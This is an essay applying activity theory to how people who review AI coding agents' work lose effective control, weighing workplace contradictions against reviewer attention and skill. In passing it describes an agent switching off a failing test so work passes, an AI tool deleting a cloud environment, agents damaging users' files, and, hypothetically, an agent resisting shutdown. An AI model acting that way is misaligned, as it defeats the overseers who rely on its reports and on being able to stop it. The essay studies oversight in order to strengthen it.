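# Activity theory and the loss of human control over AI agents

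## What activity theory says and what overseeing an AI agent involves

Activity theory is an approach to studying human work and learning. It began with the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky in the 1920s, and since the 1980s researchers in Helsinki have developed it into a way of analysing workplaces. Activity theorists treat work as a collective system in which people with particular tools, rules and responsibilities pursue a common object. They look for the causes of problems in that system before looking for them in any one person. An AI agent is a system, built on an AI model, that turns a goal into a plan and carries out the plan with software tools. Organisations that use agents usually make someone responsible for overseeing them, but how much that person controls is often doubtful.

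The 36 people who supervised agents for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) actively ran tests and inspected outputs. When their oversight failed, they had not produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect (a fault that raises no alarm), and sometimes they misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Someone in this position can make a real effort, approve an agent's code in good faith, and still have no influence over whether the defect reaches customers.

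People who supervise agents may lose control in this way because of how the whole work system is organized. To investigate this, an activity theorist would ask who set the deadline, what the team counts as a finished review and what the reviewing is for. The obvious rival explanation is that reviewers get tired, trust the machine too much or lack the skill to catch its mistakes. *Looks Fine to Me* is not an activity-theoretical study, and neither are most field studies of agents, so people who interpret such data through activity theory are usually applying the theory afterwards.

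### Acting through tools

Vygotsky started from the idea that people rarely respond to the world directly, but use something as an intermediary. In a 1930 passage that Yrjö Engeström quotes in *Learning by Expanding* (1987), the book that set out the Helsinki group's model, Vygotsky contrasts the simple stimulus and response of elementary behaviour with a "mediated act", in which a person introduces an auxiliary stimulus and uses it to control the response. He distinguished technical tools, which act on things, from signs, or psychological tools, which act on one's own or other people's behaviour. His examples of signs include language, counting systems, maps and diagrams.

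A programmer reviewing a colleague's code might use a text editor to change the code and a checklist to guide what she does next. Activity theorists call both of these tools, or mediating artefacts. What a reviewer notices therefore depends partly on the tools she uses. Most teams review code in a "diff", a display of the changed lines, which makes a bad new line easy to see but does not show a safety check that the author forgot to write.

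### Activity, action and operation

Vygotsky's unit of analysis was still one person with a tool. His pupil Alexei Leontiev argued that much of what people do makes no sense when each person is studied alone, and he gave the example of a primeval hunt. A beater wants food, yet he frightens game away from himself, towards hunters waiting in ambush. His behaviour makes sense only when one considers the other hunters and the custom of sharing the kill.

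Leontiev therefore distinguished three levels. An activity is what the group is engaged in, here the hunt, and its motive is its object, food. An action, such as driving the herd, is what an individual does to reach a conscious goal. An operation is a routine someone uses, mostly without thinking, to carry out an action under the conditions at hand. In a software team, the activity is making software that works. Reviewing a particular change is an action whose goal is to decide whether to accept it. Scrolling, recognising a familiar loop and pressing the "approve" button are operations, at least for a practised reviewer.

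What a person does can move between these levels. Leontiev's *The Problem of Activity and Psychology* (1978) describes a learner driver for whom changing gear is at first an action with its own goal. Later it becomes only a means of changing speed, and the driver is no longer conscious of it. Leontiev's example is about driving, but approving an AI agent's work could plausibly change in the same way. A reviewer who once decided each case may come to press the button as a step in clearing the queue. When circumstances obstruct a routine, it breaks up into separate conscious actions again. The same action can also serve different activities, so two reviews that look identical may have different motives, one aimed at good software and the other at meeting a performance target.

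Leontiev thought that operations sooner or later pass to machines. He did not regard this as a loss of control, since the person who solves a problem with a calculator is still the one solving it, and the machine's operations still realise that person's action. Only a "crazy" machine that had escaped human domination, he remarked, could carry out operations that served nobody's goal. Agents fit this picture awkwardly. A programmer hands over a goal, and the agent works out the intermediate goals, which in Leontiev's scheme belongs to actions and so to people. (Whether an agent is therefore more than a tool is a dispute of its own.)

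### The activity system

Leontiev described collective activity but never drew a model of it. Engeström drew one as a triangle with six parts, and this "activity system" became the standard unit of analysis in the Helsinki tradition. The definitions below follow Sannino and Engeström's *Cultural-historical activity theory* (2018), and the software team is an invented example.

| Part | Meaning | In a software team that reviews code |
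|---|---|---|
| Subject | The person or subgroup whose point of view the analyst takes | The programmer who reviews a change |
| Object | What the activity aims at, and what gives it its motive | Software that works |
| Tools | The physical and symbolic means of acting on the object | Editor, tests, diff display, checklist |
| Rules | Explicit and unspoken norms that constrain actions | One approval per change; do not keep colleagues waiting |
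| Community | Everyone who shares the general object | Programmers, testers, product manager, support staff |
| Division of labour | Who does what, and who has power over whom | Juniors write, seniors approve, the manager fixes the release date |

The object is the hardest of the six to define. Sannino and Engeström separate the general object of an activity from the specific object that a participant faces at a given moment. In medicine, the general object is health and illness, and the specific object is a particular patient's complaint. Practitioners who agree on the general object tend to describe it differently when pressed for details, depending on their history and their place in the division of labour. For the software team's reviewer, the specific object is the forty altered lines in front of her. The general object is the product's reliability, which may get little of her attention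 on a busy day.

In *Learning by Expanding*, Engeström uses a study of pilots to argue for a collective unit of analysis. Psychologists at Cambridge had put Royal Air Force pilots in a simulator and found that their skill declined when they had to do all parts of the task together, but not when they worked on one part for a long time. The pilots were often unaware of the decline and blamed the apparatus or the experimenter. The psychologists attributed it to a failure of central control in the pilot's head. Engeström objected that flying looks solitary but depends on an elaborate division of labour, especially between pilot and ground control. He suggested looking there for explanations of both breakdowns and exceptional performances, though he had no data on the pilots that would decide between the two readings. When someone reviews an AI agent's code, one can likewise look for explanations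 of their performance in the reviewer alone or in the division of labour around them.

He also made the stronger claim that where labour is divided, individuals mostly take part in activities without being fully conscious of the objects and motives, so the activity seems to control the individual. On that view, partial loss of control is an ordinary condition of working in an organisation, and agents would worsen a loss of control that already existed.

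### Contradictions and disturbances

So far, the model only lists the parts of an activity system. The concept of contradiction makes it a theory of change. *Expansive Learning at Work* (Engeström, 2001) defines contradictions as "historically accumulating structural tensions" within and between activity systems, and distinguishes them from problems or conflicts.

A 1986 study of Finnish office cleaners, which Sannino and Engeström retell, illustrates what "historically" means here. Asked to vacuum a room, many of the cleaners dragged the machine to the far end and worked clumsily backwards to the door. One explained that this was how to avoid leaving footprints, although a vacuumed floor doesn't show any. The habit came from the weekly wet scrubbing of the home, which spread in Finland during campaigns against tuberculosis. The cleaners' employer sold a measured "appropriate level of cleanness"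 on a timed schedule, but many of them still aimed for a spotless home, did more than their instructions required and suffered for it. Their seemingly personal clumsiness came from combining two forms of cleaning from different periods.

Engeström sorts contradictions into four kinds, and in *Learning by Expanding* he finds all of them in the work of a general practitioner. The primary kind lies within a single part of the system. Following Marx, he traces it to capitalism, under which everything is both useful and for sale. The drugs a doctor prescribes are both remedies and commodities that a company advertises for profit. A reviewer's hour has a similar double character, because it protects the software and costs the firm money.

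A secondary contradiction arises between parts of the system. The doctor's tools include a classification of diseases, but patients increasingly bring partly social, partly psychological complaints that do not fit it. According to Engeström's 2001 article, such contradictions typically arise when a system adopts a new technology that conflicts with an old rule or division of labour. Suppose the software team adopts an agent that writes ten times as many changes as its programmers did, and keeps the rule that a human approves each one. The new tool then conflicts with the old rule, even though nobody has misbehaved.

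Tertiary contradictions arise between the established form of an activity and a more advanced one. For example, health administrators order doctors to adopt the procedures of a more integrated medicine, and the doctors comply formally but keep working the old way. Similarly, a firm might rename its programmers "supervisors of agents" but keep promoting whoever writes the most code. Karanasios, Riisla and Simeonova, in *Exploring the use of contradictions and tensions in activity theory studies*, give the looser example of an activity before and after a new information system arrives. That would cover almost any software rollout, whereas Engeström requires a new object and motive.

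The remaining kind, which he calls quaternary, lies between linked activities. For example, a patient may resist a doctor's advice to live differently because the patient's daily life is an activity with its own object. For the software team, one linked activity is the business of the company that makes the agent. If that company changes the underlying model to suit other customers, what the reviewers have learned about the agent's usual mistakes is suddenly out of date.

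Karanasios and colleagues stress that researchers can't observe a contradiction directly and can only infer it from its manifestations. These include disturbances, which are departures from the normal course of work, such as a release that breaks or a reviewer who approves a long change in four seconds. Contradictions also lead people to try to redesign the work, and Engeström calls the most ambitious of these attempts expansive learning. Engeström and Sannino's *Discursive manifestations of contradictions in organizational change efforts* (2011) is the most careful attempt to explain how to infer contradictions from their manifestations. They worked through the full 189,398-word transcript of eight sessions of a Change Laboratory, a series of workshops in which practitioners and researchers analyse and redesign the practitioners' work. They identified dilemmas, conflicts, critical conflicts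 (inner doubts that paralyse a person between opposed motives) and double binds. In a double bind, people repeatedly face pressing alternatives that are equally unacceptable, as when a reviewer must either approve code unread or hold up everyone's release.

Inferring a contradiction from a disturbance is the delicate step in any such analysis. A four-second approval may result from a mismatch between tool and rule, or from the reviewer being tired. Critics have other doubts about the model, but this one matters whenever someone applies the model to data on agents. In practice, a team that withdraws a broken release has dealt with the disturbance, but if a contradiction caused it, another disturbance will follow.

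### How an agent works and when a person can step in

An agent consists of an AI model and an ordinary program that surrounds it. A programmer types a goal, such as fixing a bug that logs customers out. The program passes the goal to the model with a list of software tools for opening and editing files, running tests and searching the web. The model produces a plan and then a request to use one of the tools. The program executes the request and returns the result, and the model revises the plan if necessary and produces the next request. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the job is done, possibly after hundreds of requests. Engineers call each request an action and use "tools" only for the programs on the list, whereas in Leontiev's activity theory an action requires a conscious goal and almost anything can be a tool.

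Human oversight means monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce risk, whether before, during or after a run. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, says a person may set the goal, approve the plan, confirm a transaction, watch the stream of steps, intervene, inspect the finished product or investigate an incident. Each of these roles comes with different information and a different workload. For example, someone who approves a plan to "delete the temporary files" cannot know that the agent will later run the command on the wrong folder.

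During the run, the reviewer can see the folder's name if the agent stops for a permission prompt, a request for a person to approve one action before the agent carries it out. But she is then looking at one command out of hundreds and may have little idea what it is for. After the run, she can examine the whole result at leisure. How much this helps depends on whether the result can be reversed. An email to ten thousand customers cannot be recalled. Inspection is more useful for code, because a change usually waits for approval before it joins the product, so inspecting it can still alter the outcome.

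At a week-long seminar in 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg drew a related distinction between oversight at run time and at inspection time. Decisions at design time, such as whether to build in a stop button, support this oversight. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, records her point that the European Union's AI Act is narrower. It requires oversight of high-risk systems during use, by people with the competence, training and authority to stop the system or override its output. She listed how to arrange this for more autonomous agents as an open question.

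### When an overseer has lost control

The seminar's participants held that effective oversight depends on four things: epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. The list comes from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which bases it on the purpose of oversight. If that purpose is to reduce risk, the overseer must have an action available that averts the risk, know enough to choose it, have the self-control to go through with it and want to do so.

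Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while an admissions officer using software that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or objections that the organisation routinely ignores. An agent that resisted being switched off would be the extreme case of missing causal power, but an overseer also lacks it when their approval arrives after the release has gone out.

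Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would lead to. This knowledge need not be perfect, but it must be at least partly independent of the agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can independently see what is happening in it. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary of its work does not meet this standard.

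Sterz and colleagues define self-control as overseers' ability to decide on any available course of action and follow it through, which includes staying attentive. Their example is supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which is so dull that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander, so on this definition the failure comes from the job as much as from the person doing it. Finally, overseers have fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop someone with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but suggests that more satisfying work would at least make fitting intentions more likely.

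Effective control is an overseer's real ability to notice that an agent is going wrong and to change the outcome in time. An overseer has lost it when any one of the four conditions fails badly enough to remove that ability, regardless of the approval record. An overseer can lose control over one type of error and keep it over another. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* may well have had control over faults that crash a program, but they had none over the silent defects they missed. Most of them seem to have had causal power and good intentions, but they lacked epistemic access and did not know it.

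*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which presents the framework that grew out of the seminar, measures oversight differently, by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The two measures can give different results. If a team's agent happens to make no serious mistakes for six months, the team has a clean record even if its reviewers lost the ability to catch one in the second week. The conditions are the better guide to whether control has been lost, though they are harder to observe than accidents and rest on conceptual argument, not on experiments. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds this typical of the field, where most work is either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of rather artificial checking tasks.

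Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility, and that an overseer is effective exactly when she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. It follows that a well-meaning reviewer who could not have known about a defect is not morally responsible for it, even if her name is on the approval. Gaube and colleagues call this arrangement an illusion of human control, in which people carry the responsibility for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

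The four conditions can establish that control was lost, but not why. Suppose a reviewer did not know that the agent had switched off a failing test. She may have skimmed a page where the change was plain to see. Or her team may allow only four minutes for each review, using a display that collapses test files by default, while her manager counts approvals. Both explanations can be true of the same review, but the fixes for them are quite different.

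## The view that control is lost through conflicts in the work system

A reviewer who fails to notice that an agent has switched off a failing test may simply have skimmed the page. An activity theorist would accept that, but would also ask why skimming had become a sensible way to do the job. On the strong version of this view, a fresher and better-trained replacement working with the same deadline, display and approval rule would also be approving changes she didn't understand within a few months. If she kept control, that prediction would be wrong, and the original failure would be explained mostly by the person.

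*I Don't Trust Any Professional Research Tool* (2026), an activity-theoretical study of blind and low-vision researchers, also attributes the barriers they meet to structural contradictions rather than personal limitations. Nobody appears to have published the whole argument for AI agents. The five mechanisms below combine general claims from activity theory with data mostly from studies that did not use the theory, so the connection between them is an interpretation.

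### Review becomes a routine

Leontiev's learner driver stops thinking about the gear lever, and people may similarly stop thinking about approvals. Bertelsen and Bødker (2003), in *Activity Theory*, a chapter on how people use computers, stress that actions can become automatic and later require conscious attention again. They watched people draw technical diagrams in a specialised editor. An experienced user kept tidying his diagram while explaining something else, whereas students had to concentrate on the tidying. But a small difference in keypad layout can make someone who types her PIN without thinking stop and try to remember it.

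Gaube and colleagues count only deliberate activity as human oversight. On their definition, a reviewer who has come to press the approve button out of habit, without deliberate judgement, is no longer overseeing, even though the approval record looks the same as before.

The best evidence on what brings attention back comes from *Acting under uncertainty* (Norros, 2004), which describes an automated plant that made gears for tractor engines. Norros's group at VTT, a Finnish research centre, drew on activity theory among other approaches. They followed the new machinery for the 15 months it took to reach normal running, then came back 18 months later and recorded every disturbance for 24 hours. There were still about three an hour, and dealing with them took up a quarter of the time. The operators handled 67% of them by routine, without looking for a cause.

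One fault in those 24 hours began at 22:33, when a robot placed a gear crookedly and the machine stopped. An operator removed the piece, reset the machine, watched one cycle and left. The fault recurred at 22:51, 22:52, 23:07 and 23:18, and each time he or his colleague did the same thing. They started to discuss the cause only at the sixth stop. They blamed a sensor, then the robot's program, then a rough edge that one of them sanded down. After the thirteenth stop, the first operator went back to the program, spent half an hour on it and fixed the problem, almost six hours after it began. Norros concludes that repetition can become routine but can also lead people to reflect.

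These operators were responding to a machine that kept stopping, but a silent defect in an agent's code doesn't stop anything. A reviewer can approve a change that lacks a safety check, the button works as usual, and the consequences may turn up months later in someone else's department. Nothing interrupts the reviewer's routine and turns it back into a conscious action. This is probably the strongest part of the activity-theoretical case, though Norros's operators were tending robots, and extending her finding to AI agents is an inference.

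A slide into routine doesn't explain everything. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* ran tests and inspected outputs, so they were hardly working automatically, and they still missed defects. A slide into routine also doesn't favour activity theory over psychology. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes something similar using the distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, and adds that people do not easily switch to the slow kind in the middle of a task.

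### The object splits between speed and correctness

Every review team wants correct software and wants it soon. This is a primary contradiction in Engeström's sense. Bertelsen and Bødker give an example from their own project, in which the designers had to weigh building the best possible editor against their time and resources. A team can live with such a tension for years. Agents increase it by making code quick and easy to write, so that review becomes the step that takes the most time and effort.

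Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used language models to help them analyse 3,100 articles and Reddit threads about code review. They report a common complaint that agents produce code faster than people can review it, which makes review the bottleneck. They did not use activity theory, but in its terms, once a manager talks about review as a bottleneck, the object of review has begun to shift from finding out whether the code works to clearing the queue.

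Sometimes management adds another object of its own. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) recounts that Amazon told its engineers to use its AI coding tool for at least 80% of their weekly work. This target measured use of the tool rather than whether the software worked. Weeks later the tool deleted and recreated a cloud environment, which led to a 13-hour outage. Huang's account is second-hand and does not show that the target caused the outage.

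Norros's concept of the "core task" helps explain why speed tends to win even where nobody has decided that it should. The core task is whatever a worker must take into account in every situation, given the purpose of the work and the limits that decide its outcome. Norros observes that ordinary days seldom test those limits, so people may drift towards shortcuts that usually work. A code reviewer's core task is to decide whether a change would do harm if it were released. She can see the length of the queue every hour, but she may learn about a wrong approval only once a year. This drift weakens fitting intentions, one of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, and it can do so even when the reviewer acts in good faith.

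### Rules for human-paced work meet an agent's output

The rule that one person approves each change makes sense if another person wrote the change, spent a day on it and can explain it. Whoever wrote the rule had no reason to state these assumptions. Norros (1996), in *System disturbances as springboard for development of operators' expertise*, argues that such assumptions fail because designers cannot foresee exactly how a system will have to operate, especially when it is complex and flexible. She was writing about factories, but the argument also applies to review procedures, since people design those too.

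Agarwal and colleagues studied code review in public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Projects merged agent-written changes several times faster than human-written ones, and reviewers discussed them less. For 40.1% of the agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had given the agent the task. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. These teams may be formally following an approval rule without getting the review by a second person that the rule was meant to ensure.

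The same data show a trend in the other direction. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, close to the steady level for human-written changes. This drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that volume alone weakens a review rule. Perhaps teams noticed the conflict and reorganised, as activity theorists would expect when a contradiction becomes acute, but the figures can't establish that, and they don't measure how closely anyone reviewed the changes. Agarwal and colleagues add that whether the rate for agent-written changes is above or below the human rate depends on whether one counts the developer who invoked the agent as an independent reviewer or as the author.

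A more direct counterexample is *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (2026), a case study of software development with agents. It argues that people can sustain an agent's pace if they build enough of their own judgement into the software's architecture and into automatic controls, and that the pace they can reach depends on how mature those controls are. (The study also reports that long sessions with the agents caused physical strain and took attention away from relationships.) If the argument is right, the conflict between tool and rule is real but can be resolved. An activity theorist could accept that, because the theory holds that people resolve contradictions by redesigning the work. The finding does count against the view that doubling the output must make reviewers lose control.

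### Delegation takes away the practice that built judgement

When people hand part of their work to a machine, they usually lose some practice. Bertelsen and Bødker describe how people who drew technical diagrams by hand checked the syntax as they went, until the makers of the diagram editor built the checking into the software. Little was lost, because the software checks syntax reliably and nobody has to check its results. Handing programming to an agent is different because someone still has to judge the code, and that person learned to judge code largely by writing it.

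Martinez Marroquin and Senadji (2025), in *Activity theory as framework for analysis of workplace learning technologies*, offer some support for this from research on learning. They started with 108 papers on learning at work, kept the 13 that dealt with informal learning among knowledge workers, and modelled this learning as an activity system. They then looked in each part of the system for contradictions with formal education. For instance, people at work learn when a problem demands it, and mostly from their peers, whereas course designers assume a set syllabus and a teacher. They used these contrasts to derive requirements for learning technology, which they compared with what ChatGPT can do. They concluded that ChatGPT suits some aspects of workplace learning particularly well and needs further development for others. The study has no field data of its own and is not about oversight.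 But if people learn mainly by working through problems, they lose chances to learn when an agent takes over those problems.

Norros saw an organisation create a skill gap in roughly this way. The gear plant's managers wanted six equally skilled operators and planned to rotate them through all the jobs. Production pressure hindered the rotation, and the differences in expertise grew. By the time of the 24-hour observation, one operator spent 47% of his working time on disturbances and another spent none, although their job descriptions were the same. Deadline pressure could likewise split a software team into people who still write code by hand and people who only approve code.

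However, her findings do not support the extreme version of the bet about replacement, and she gives the individual a good deal of weight. She treats a worker's "orientation" to disturbances as partly a personal relationship to the work, and suspects that two people with equal experience can develop quite differently because of it. The later *Understanding Acting in Complex Environments* (Norros, 2017) reports that people differ in how far their habits help them to interpret a situation, and that this predicts how well they master their work.

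### Linked activities pass on responsibility without authority

A reviewer's work depends on other departments and firms, each with its own object. The company that sells the agent wants a model that suits many customers. Her managers want releases on the promised date, and the compliance department wants a form showing that a named person approved every change. They all give her some responsibility without the power to change the model, the date or the form.

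Bertelsen and Bødker found a mild conflict of this kind in their project, where the editor's makers wanted a conceptually clean tool while the engineers needed help with discussion and documentation. Gedera and Griffiths (2026) describe a current example in *Reshaping business education*, an activity-theoretical study of AI teaching assistants. They introduce the term "spatial misalignment contradiction" for infrastructural friction between a local institution and an outside AI provider.

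Operators at the gear plant had responsibility without authority. They told Norros about 16 projects for improving the system, two of which would have changed its design, for example by reworking the central control system to remove bottlenecks. Management made no adequate decision about these two, and the company later moved the foreman, its expert on the technology, to another position. Norros also discusses operators who diagnose and fix the causes of problems privately. They become personally answerable for any side effects, and because they keep quiet about the repair, the designers never learn that the design was at fault. A code reviewer who keeps her own list of the agent's typical mistakes is in much the same position.

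An approval record can make this loss of control hard to see. Huang, who does not use activity theory, argues that people authorise whole tasks, agents make their decisions one operation at a time, and the harm appears only in the outcome. A record might contain forty-seven approvals and still not show what they led to. In such a case the reviewer lacks causal power, which perfect concentration would not supply. An account based on attention and skill has particular trouble explaining this mechanism. An economist could identify it without activity theory, by asking what each party has an incentive to do.

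### A review team whose agents double the changes

Suppose a team sets aside 20 hours a week to review 40 code changes, which allows 30 minutes for each. If agents double the number of changes to 80 and the review hours stay fixed, the time per change falls to 15 minutes.

When the number of changes doubles, a reviewer can lose more than half the time she has to look for problems the tests missed in each one. Suppose she needs 10 minutes to open a change, find out what it is for and read the test results. If she used to have 30 minutes per change and now has 15, the time left to look for those problems falls from 20 minutes to five, a cut of three quarters.

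The team could spend the full 30 minutes on every change. Its reviewers would then finish 40 changes a week and leave another 40 waiting, so after four weeks the queue would hold 160 changes, or another four weeks' work. Or they could spend the full 30 minutes on only the 20 riskiest changes, which would take 10 hours and leave 10 minutes for each of the other 60, only enough time to open them. This second option may be the best available, but someone would have to know which 20 changes are riskiest before anyone has examined them.

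Bertelsen and Bødker hold that when one part of an activity system changes, the whole system becomes unstable and has to develop until it regains its balance. In this team the tools change first. The written rules still require one approval per change, but the reviewers begin to follow an unwritten rule that a change may go through if its tests pass. The object of the activity changes too. In January the reviewer wanted to know whether forty altered lines were safe, and by March she wants an empty queue before the release. As the subject of the activity, she now makes twice as many decisions a week, settles into a routine and learns less from each decision.

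The division of labour shifts too, although nobody decided that it should. The juniors who used to write changes now give goals to agents, and so miss the practice that would have made them good reviewers. When a senior asks the junior responsible why a line is there, the junior doesn't know either. In the wider community, support staff hear about defects from customers before the reviewers do. The product manager has got used to 80 changes a week and promised customers features that depend on that pace. Going back to 40 would mean breaking those promises, so the team is stuck with the new arrangement.

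Whoever invents an example like this controls every step and can easily make it support the view. The arithmetic assumes that agent-written changes take as long to review as human-written ones, but Agarwal and colleagues note that published studies disagree about which are larger. There is also little direct evidence for how one change spreads to the rest of the system. Bertelsen and Bødker admit that they did not know whether a different management strategy would have affected how people used the editor in their own project, though they suspected it would.

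### What activity theorists have studied so far

*The Impact of Generative AI Coding Assistants on Developers* (Flores-Saviaga, Hanrahan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to examining the supervision of agents. The researchers watched ten visually impaired developers, six of them with no vision, work with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types and answers questions in a chat window. In a session of about 90 minutes, each participant received some training, wrote a program that counts the days until the user's next birthday, corrected errors in Copilot's code, and gave an interview. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently. The team then used activity theory to distinguish contradictions, which they regard as systemic, from "misalignments", which are local mismatches that may not call for systemic change.

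Participants often felt that they had gained control. One compared himself to an airline pilot monitoring a plane that mostly flies itself. He noticed that Copilot's first attempt wrongly assumed the dates would always fall in the same year, and said he had seen it make that kind of mistake before. His oversight worked because he had experience, which fits the argument about practice.

Other participants lost control in small ways. Many screen-reader users navigate with the Tab key, which also accepts suggestions in Copilot. One developer pressed it and could not tell whether he had accepted code. Approval had become an operation here, but through a clash between an old habit and a new tool rather than through hundreds of repeated reviews. A developer who used screen magnification missed suggestions outside the enlarged area. The steady stream of suggestions also made it hard to think, and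 one man switched off his speech output for a while whenever it got too much. Flores-Saviaga and colleagues call such breaks "AI timeouts" and recommend that designers provide for them.

The study is small, and these developers used Copilot as an assistant that waited for their next keystroke, not as an agent that works through a long task alone. The analysis also covers only the subject, the tool and the object. Participants did a set exercise alone for an afternoon, with no release date or manager, so the study provides no evidence about deadlines, review rules or the vendor's interests. The Tab problem looks more like a misalignment than one of Engeström's historically accumulated tensions, because a different key for accepting suggestions would solve it.

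In *Application of activity theory to analysis of human-related accidents*, Yoon, Ham and Yoon (2016) built a method of accident analysis around the activity system and tried it on two cases from Korean nuclear power plants. For comparison, they analysed the same cases with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, an established taxonomy of human error. They report that their method identified meaningful factors in the work context that existing methods cannot easily supply.

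That result does not show that the rules, the community and the division of labour caused the accidents, since analysts who set out to examine these factors will find something to write down under each heading. *A new approach to accident analysis based on activity system model* (2016), a doctoral thesis that develops the same approach, presents activity theory as a way of describing human activities in their context, not as a model of causation. It recommends the theory because it encourages analysts to consider as many possible causes as they can. An investigator may find that very useful, but it is a much weaker claim than the bet about replacement, which is about causes.

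No published study appears to apply activity theory directly to people who oversee AI agents. In *Servants and masters*, Allen, White and colleagues (2022) used the theory to study human and AI roles at the oil company BP, but they interviewed 11 purchasing staff about their perceptions of AI, before today's kind of agents existed. The interviewees thought AI would affect most jobs in the company, but not their own.

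Researchers who study the oversight of AI have mostly used theories other than activity theory. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* probably comes closest to this view, because it uses work design theory and describes the design of the overseer's job as an overlooked but critical dimension. Fieldwork on agents has also begun, for example in scientific settings (Passi and Singh, 2026, *The Oversight Fallacy*). To test the five mechanisms, someone would have to follow a review team from before it started using agents until well afterwards, and record its hours, its unwritten rules and who still writes code. Norros's work at the gear plant spanned 33 months, and a software team would probably change its agents several times in that period.

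## The view that control is lost through the reviewer's attention and skill

The argument that control is lost through conflicts in the work system relies heavily on queues, deadlines and managers. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had none of these. Each worked with a coding agent on six short programming tasks, two of which contained a silent defect, and the researchers had warned them that the automatic checks covered only basic functionality. They still fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

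If people fail like this in a quiet laboratory, perhaps nobody needs a theory of activity systems to explain why they fail at work. An activity theorist could reply that a laboratory session is also an activity, and that its object may be just to finish. One participant admitted making less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. But the simpler explanation, that control is lost through the reviewer's attention and skill, has older evidence. Psychologists found the same weaknesses in pilots and plant operators decades before anyone supervised an AI agent. Four of these weaknesses matter here and are easy to confuse: falling vigilance, automation bias, approval fatigue and loss of skill.

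### Watching for rare faults

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, draws on earlier experiments on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. These experiments showed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that an alarm has to replace the human watcher, but this raises the question of who notices when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

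A more reliable agent is therefore harder to watch, because its faults are rarer. Many developers have largely stopped trying. The 17 whom Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* rarely followed an agent's work while it ran, and some just took an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. Vigilance research doesn't explain this well, because it concerns people who are trying to watch. The interviewers suspected that these developers gave their agents such small tasks that watching seemed unnecessary.

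Attention may also lapse from one task to the next. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Participants also improved over the session, fixing 10 of 36 defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after they had seen their first results. Tiredness alone would have made them worse. Their attention seems to have depended more on whether they had recently seen something go wrong than on how long they had been working.

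### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias means accepting a machine's answer over contrary evidence, or failing to look for such evidence because the machine has raised no alarm. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites 2010 work by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that experts are also prone to it and that neither training nor instructions had prevented it.

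In one task in *Looks Fine to Me*, the agent had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Testing a cancelled charge would not have revealed the defect, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the total should then have been zero. Across all the tasks with silent defects, there were 71 cases, and in 23 of them participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five other cases, they produced output that revealed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

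Those five cases come closest to automation bias in the strict sense, but someone who didn't understand the code would have behaved the same way, and skill clearly mattered. Self-rated beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Programming skill seems to protect a reviewer, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

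### Answering too many prompts

Approval fatigue is narrower than the other weaknesses because it covers only the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Apparently users can be critical when the agent asks them bigger questions less often. In the company's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on. The 97% approval rate is weak evidence by itself, because most of the commands were probably safe and Anthropic cites the figure to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check.

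Even a fresh reviewer could not properly assess some prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents causing problems with users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Fatigue could explain the first group, but even an alert reviewer in the second could lack the epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require. Reports of accidents also don't show how often automatic approval does no harm.

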